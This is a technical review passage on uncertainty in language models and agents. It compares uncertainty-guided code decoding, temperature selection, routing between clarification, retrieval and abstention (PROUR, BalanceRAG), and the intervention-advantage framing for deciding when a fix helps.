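Taparia and colleagues cite AdaDec, a method for generating code, as one fix for decoding uncertainty. In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) first examined programs that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B got wrong with greedy decoding. They found 46 points where the code first departed from a correct solution, often because the right token ranked second or third. The median entropy over the next token was 1.26 at these points and 0.03 elsewhere.

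At each token, AdaDec works as follows.

1. It computes the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token.
2. If the entropy is below a threshold learned for that model, it picks the likeliest token as usual.
3. Otherwise, it takes the three likeliest tokens and extends each one greedily by five more.
4. It keeps the token whose continuation has the highest average log-probability.

Suppose one token has probability 0.5 and leads to five tokens at 0.6 each, while another has probability 0.3 and leads to five at 0.9 each. The average log-probabilities over all six tokens are −0.54 and −0.29, so AdaDec picks the second token, while greedy decoding would pick the first.

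The tests covered nine models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average gain over greedy decoding, in percentage points of problems solved, and the extra time per problem. AdapT, from *Hot or Cold?*, raises the temperature for tokens that are hard to predict, mainly at the start of code blocks.

| Benchmark | AdapT | Beam search | AdaDec | Extra time, beam search | Extra time, AdaDec |
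|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 1.42 | 3.05 | 3.59 | 7.35 s | 0.75 s |
| MBPP+ | 0.59 | 4.00 | 7.61 | 2.13 s | 0.32 s |
| DevEval | −0.47 | 1.45 | 4.53 | 24.62 s | 7.47 s |

AdaDec compared candidates at only 6.75% of tokens on average, which explains much of its speed advantage over beam search. Its accuracy advantage is less consistent. Beam search did better with four of the nine models on HumanEval+. On MBPP+, AdaDec improved the scores of three Qwen3 models by 10.8 to 20.9 points. The other six models gained an average of 3.2 points with AdaDec and 2.5 with beam search.

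The experiment also lacks a control that compares candidates at the same number of randomly chosen tokens, which would show how much the entropy trigger contributes. Even with that control, the trigger would still be a single score that is also high when there are several good ways to write the next line.

In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues got much worse results when they used uncertainty to guide code generation. With three small models, adaptive decoding lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 configurations, and regenerating uncertain programs lowered it in 11 of 12. Regenerating programs based on verification raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval. Their decoding method may differ from AdaDec, but the results suggest that gains from uncertainty-guided decoding depend heavily on the details.

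### Choosing the temperature by cause

No 2026 study appears to have set the temperature for each question according to the diagnosed cause of the model's uncertainty. The closest methods use other signals. Troshin and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether random sampling would cause an error at a given token, and use greedy decoding where it predicts one. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose temperatures from the model's internal states, with success on the task as the reward. *HalluPrism* (2026) diagnoses types of failure in models that handle both images and text, but keeps the temperature at zero.

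Choosing a temperature for each question could help when a system can check its answers. Orly and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Spreading the attempts over the best mix of temperatures usually raised this chance only modestly compared with using one temperature tuned to the number of attempts. But they used the same mix for every question, so some attempts on each question were at unsuitable temperatures.

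Suppose two questions need different temperatures. Each attempt succeeds 3% of the time at the right temperature, 2% of the time at an intermediate temperature, and never at the other question's temperature. With 20 attempts per question, using the intermediate temperature solves each question with probability 0.33, while splitting the attempts evenly between the other two temperatures gives 0.26. A system that knew which temperature each question needed would reach 0.46. A diagnosis would have to predict the best temperature to get this gain, and knowing that a question is ambiguous or that the model lacks a fact may not be enough.

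## Choosing between fixes by the kind of uncertainty

Clarification, retrieval and changes to sampling each repair some errors. The main practical claim for decomposition is that diagnosing each error and picking the matching fix will repair more errors than a simple policy would. Taparia and colleagues cite systems such as Self-Routing RAG and AdaDec in support, but neither system chooses among these three fixes.

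### When a diagnosis beats always retrieving

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Missing knowledge causes 60 of them, ambiguity causes 30 and unlucky sampling causes 10. The matching fix repairs 70% of errors, and any other fix repairs 10%. (All of these figures are invented.)

Retrieving every time repairs 0.7 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 46 errors, and a perfect diagnosis repairs 70. If the diagnosis is right for a share a of the errors, it repairs

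70a + 10(1 − a) = 10 + 60a

This exceeds 46 only when a is above 0.6, which is also the share of errors that come from missing knowledge. Always retrieving amounts to diagnosing missing knowledge every time, which is right for 60% of errors, so a real diagnosis has to be right more often than that to do better.

This standard could be hard to meet. The best of the six models that Liu, Peng and colleagues tested identified the right cause in 55% of cases. Diagnosis with that accuracy would repair 43 errors in this example, three fewer than always retrieving. The comparison is rough because their cases had a different mix of causes.

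The break-even accuracy changes if some fixes work better or use more resources than others. The table assumes that the diagnosis is equally accurate for every cause and that its mistakes are split evenly between the other two causes. It converts the resources used into an equivalent number of repaired answers and subtracts that number from the totals.

| Change to the example | Best policy with one fix | Its net repairs | Perfect diagnosis | Break-even accuracy |
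|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always retrieve | 46 | 70 | 60% |
| Retrieval also repairs 40% of ambiguity errors | Always retrieve | 55 | 70 | 73% |
| Retrieval repairs only 30% of knowledge errors | Always clarify | 28 | 46 | 50% |
| Each clarification costs 0.2 | Always retrieve | 46 | 64 | 70% |
| Each retrieval costs 0.1 | Always retrieve | 36 | 64 | 50% |

The second row could apply when retrieved passages cover both readings of a question. In the third row, the search often fails to find the missing fact, so always asking the user becomes the baseline that other policies must outperform.

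A simple policy could also retrieve for all 100 errors, then ask for clarification on the 54 that remain. If clarification works as well after a failed retrieval as before one, this repairs about 68 errors, almost as many as a perfect diagnosis would. The system would have to recognise which answers were still wrong, but it wouldn't need to know why. The main disadvantage is that users would have to answer 54 questions instead of 30.

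### Fixes that break right answers

The example covers only wrong answers, but an error detector also flags some right ones, and a fix can turn these into errors. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a rule for when fixing is worthwhile. If p is the share of cases that fail without the fix, r the share of failures it repairs and d the share of successes it ruins, the success rate changes by

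pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In the invented example, always retrieving has r = 0.46. If it also made 10% of right answers wrong (d = 0.1), it would help only when the model was wrong on more than 18% of questions. A perfect diagnosis, with r = 0.7 and the same d, would lower that threshold to 12.5%.

Vasudev and colleagues tested this with a small model that monitors an agent and predicts whether it will fail. When the predicted risk of failure is high enough, the system either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but using it on HotpotQA questions cut the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% at best. With Qwen3 8B, the success rate was 57.0% without interventions, 51.0% when the predictor guided them, and 49.0% when the system intervened equally often without using the predictor.

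The same kind of intervention helped on the household tasks in ALFWorld. In a trial on 50 tasks, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The Qwen3 8B agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted an improvement. In the full test of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

These interventions show that accurate error detection can still lead to worse results. However, they were generic warnings and retries, so fixes matched to a cause might not do as badly.

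### An agent that asks, checks or acts

The closest test of targeted fixes used PROUR, the full system that Li and colleagues built for agents handling simulated customer requests. PROUR chooses between asking the customer and checking the company's systems. The agents in Matsnev's experiments also reported two kinds of uncertainty, but their only available fix was to ask the user.

When an airline customer asks to move to a later flight, an agent that relies on questions may find out what the customer means by "later", but then ask for a ticket number it could have looked up. One that relies on lookups may find the reservation and the available flights, but book the wrong flight because it never asked what "later" meant.

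Before each step, PROUR works as follows.

1. A model writes five interpretations of the customer's goal, each without seeing the others.
2. For each interpretation, it proposes four possible next actions, such as a database query with specific details filled in.
3. It pools the distinct actions and scores how likely each one is under each interpretation. This gives five distributions, p₁ to p₅, with average p̄.
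4. It computes two scores, using the same entropy split as clarification ensembling but for actions instead of answers:

   ambiguity = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)

   knowledge = average of H(pₖ)

5. If the ambiguity score is above 0.25, the system asks the customer. Otherwise, if the knowledge score is above 0.20, it checks the company's records or rules. If neither score is high enough, the agent acts.

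Suppose three of five interpretations lead to a search for flights later the same day and the other two to a search for flights the next day. If the model is certain of the action under each interpretation, the ambiguity score is 0.67 and the knowledge score is 0, so the system asks the user. If the model is instead evenly split between the same two lookups under every interpretation, the ambiguity score is 0 and the knowledge score is 0.69, so the system checks.

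The thresholds are low. If four interpretations lead to one action and the fifth leads to another, the ambiguity score is 0.50. A 94/6 split between two actions under every interpretation is enough to trigger a check.

PROUR clarifies first because the right lookup may depend on what the customer wants. Checking seats on tomorrow's flights is of little use if the customer wants to leave tonight. The argument is sensible, but Li and colleagues don't test the reverse order.

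A separate model with 1.7 billion parameters writes the questions, which go either to the customer or to a checker with read-only access to the company's records. The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning on shop conversations. They rewarded each question by how much the reply raised the log-probability of the right target. The target was the customer's true goal for questions to the customer, and the correct next action for questions to the checker.

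### What the split adds

The main test used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average number of steps. Ask-before-Plan is the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The next three rows use PROUR's trained question writer but replace the routing or remove one of the fixes.

| Policy | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps |
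|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Ask-before-Plan | 23.19% | 24.00% | 23.60% | 23.50 |
| Prompted model chooses the fix | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| Clarify only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| Check only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

PROUR's average is 4.57 points higher than Ask-before-Plan's, and it takes 2.17 fewer steps. But much of this lead comes from training the model that writes the questions. When the same small model wrote them without this training, PROUR's average fell to 22.51%, below Ask-before-Plan's. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model also used without this training, the average was 28.80%.

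The fairest way to measure what the split adds is to compare PROUR with the other policies that use the trained writer. PROUR beats the prompted model by 2.42 points and the better of the two single fixes by 3.02, but the margin of error is about six points even if we treat the three runs of each task as independent.

Li and colleagues also tested the system, without retraining it, on τ³-bench, a newer benchmark that adds telecom tasks. PROUR averaged 29.00%, compared with 26.33% for the prompted model, 26.27% for checking only and 24.83% for clarifying only. This second result in PROUR's favor is encouraging, although the benchmarks overlap, since both include shop and airline tasks. On the airline tasks, a simpler policy beat PROUR by 0.67 points on τ-bench and 6 points on τ³-bench.

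The split seems to help more with diagnosis than with completing tasks. The researchers labelled 240 steps from airline conversations according to whether the agent should ask, check or act. PROUR's average F1 over the three labels was 74.0%, compared with 54.2% for the prompted model. Yet on the airline tasks in τ-bench, PROUR's completion rate was only 1.33 points higher than the prompted model's.

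PROUR also needs 30 model calls for each decision, while the prompted model needs one, and the step counts don't include these calls. The thresholds also have to suit the model. With GLM-4-32B as both the agent and the source of the scores, the average was 33.26% with thresholds tuned for Qwen3 8B and 37.00% with thresholds tuned for GLM-4-32B.

### Most missing information is in the company's systems

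In Li and colleagues' count, 89.1% of the uncertain steps concerned the company's systems, so checking every time should be a strong baseline. If every step mattered equally and both fixes worked equally well, a diagnosis would have to be right more than 89.1% of the time to beat it.

On τ-bench, however, an agent that only checked did worse on average than one that only clarified, and it didn't beat the ordinary agent on shop tasks. One likely reason is that a task often needs several pieces of information. An agent that needs nine facts from the records and one preference from the customer can find all nine facts and still book the wrong flight. The count covers individual steps rather than failed tasks, and it includes uncertainty that the agent resolved. The ordinary agent can already look things up, so more checks may add little.

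The count may also understate how often an agent needs to ask the customer for information. When researchers labelled the steps used to tune PROUR's thresholds, their instructions treated a missing email address or order number as a fact to look up, even if the agent had to get it from the customer. If they followed the same rule in the larger count, the agent also needed to ask the customer in some of the 89.1%. A third of all the steps involved identifying a customer, reservation or similar record.

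On τ³-bench, a policy that only checks did better than one that only clarifies, so the stronger simple policy depends on the tasks. A new system should be compared with both.

### Answering, retrieving or abstaining without a diagnosis

A system can also choose between responses using only its estimated risk of error. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with two thresholds, t₁ and t₂.

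1. The model answers from memory. If its uncertainty is at most t₁, the system returns the answer.
2. Otherwise, the system retrieves passages and the model answers again. If the new uncertainty is at most t₂, the system returns the new answer.
3. If both answers are too uncertain, the system abstains.

By default, the uncertainty score is semantic entropy. The operator sets a limit on the error rate among returned answers, and the method looks for the pair of thresholds that returns the most answers within that limit.

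Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that the thresholds have to be chosen together because only questions that fail the first threshold reach retrieval. A stricter first threshold sends more easy questions to retrieval, which changes how often the answers given after retrieval are right.

Jia and colleagues test many pairs on questions with known answers. For each pair, they calculate the probability of so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. For example, if a pair returns 100 answers with 5 errors and the limit is 10%, the probability of 5 or fewer errors is about 6%. The method also corrects for the number of pairs tested. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the thresholds.

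The table gives the number of right answers that each policy returned within the error limit. "None" means that no setting met the limit.

| Dataset and limit | Model | Memory only | Always retrieve | Thresholds set separately | Thresholds set together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 11% | Llama 3.2 3B | 988 | 1,390 | 1,028 | 1,643 |
| TriviaQA, 11% | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,780 | 2,036 | 1,849 | 2,288 |
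| SQuAD v2, 11% | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 1,546 | None | 1,484 |
| SQuAD v2, 11% | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 1,803 | None | 1,784 |
| Natural Questions, 15% | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 489 | None | 447 |
| Natural Questions, 15% | Llama 3.1 8B | 158 | 734 | 698 | 709 |

In every row, setting the thresholds together beats setting them separately. On TriviaQA, where the models can answer many questions without retrieval, the method also beats always retrieving. On the other two datasets, always retrieving gives slightly more correct answers.

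The method can also limit how often the system retrieves. On TriviaQA with an error limit of 15%, allowing retrieval for at most 20% of questions reduced correct answers from 2,738 to 2,692 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2,073 to 1,781 for Llama 3.2 3B. The reported savings in computation don't account for computing the uncertainty scores, and semantic entropy requires several samples for each answer.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar pair of thresholds to language models that grade other models' answers. With an error limit of 20%, Qwen3 14B graded about 45% of TriviaQA answers without a web search.

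Neither system asks the user questions, so both can abstain when a clarifying question would have helped. If a model is split between Sterling Holloway and Scarlett Johansson for the Jungle Book question, reading the cast lists of both films may leave it just as uncertain. A system could diagnose the kind of uncertainty only for questions like this one, which fail both thresholds. On TriviaQA with a 15% limit, it would do this for 23% of questions with Llama 3.2 3B but almost none with Qwen2.5 7B.

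### Intervention advantage

Risk alone doesn't determine whether a fix is worthwhile. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage of a fix i, given everything that has happened so far (h), as

A = E[U | do i, h] − E[U | continue, h]

where U is the value of the final outcome, including any costs. The advantage is how much better the expected outcome would be with the fix than without it.

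One paper gives the example of two agents that are equally likely to be making a mistake. One is about to open the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and the other is about to email the wrong person, which isn't. Stopping the second agent is worth much more, but a score that only measures the chance of a mistake would treat both the same.

Similarly, a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the matching fix will help. When a model doesn't know who coaches Forest Green Rovers, the correct diagnosis is missing knowledge. Retrieval then has a large advantage if the search index contains the answer, but almost none otherwise.

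Chow's rule covers a simple case in which a risk threshold is enough to decide when to abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and always 0.3 for abstaining. The system should then abstain whenever the chance of error is above 30%. It needs no other information because the advantage of abstaining rises steadily with risk. The advantage of retrieving information or asking for clarification doesn't necessarily rise with risk, because some high-risk errors can't be repaired this way.

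### Predicting whether a fix will help

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) proposed and tested this definition in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They replayed agents on ALFWorld to a chosen point in a task, then from that point separately tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for handoffs and steps.

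Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Rescaling a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't change the quality of the decisions, because it kept the cases in the same order.

Changing what the predictor learned made a much bigger difference. The researchers varied the training target but kept the inputs and the type of model the same. They also kept the same rule for turning predictions into decisions, except in the last row of the table, where the rule had to handle two predictions instead of one. The table gives the regret, the average shortfall from the best available option.

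| Training target | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether the handoff will succeed | 0.124 |
| Value of the handoff | 0.094 |
| Value of continuing and value of the handoff | 0.069 |

The expert in this test was idealised, so the researchers also ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert. A system trained on the outcomes of handoffs handed over 35% of tasks and completed 45%, while one that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% and completed 37%. When every task was handed over, 40% were completed. On the researchers' own utility scale, however, the system trained on handoff outcomes scored only 0.030 higher than quitting every task immediately.

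The benefit was much smaller on question answering, where the fix was to have the same model check its work and answer again. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA difference could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced this check with one that supplied the right answer, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, but the gain on HotpotQA barely changed. The weak fix seems to have been the main limitation on GSM8K, while predicted failure may already have been a good enough guide on HotpotQA.

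Researchers could use the same approach to choose between clarification, retrieval and resampling. They would try all three fixes on a set of training questions, much as in the crossed test of labels and fixes, and train a predictor of how much each one helps. One version would use only a single uncertainty score, and another would also use the ambiguity and knowledge components. If the second version led to better choices on new questions, the components would be useful for choosing fixes, even if they did not measure what their names suggest.

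Trying every fix on every question takes extra computation and may not be necessary. In a separate ALFWorld test with four options, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the improvement with a quarter of the additional trials.
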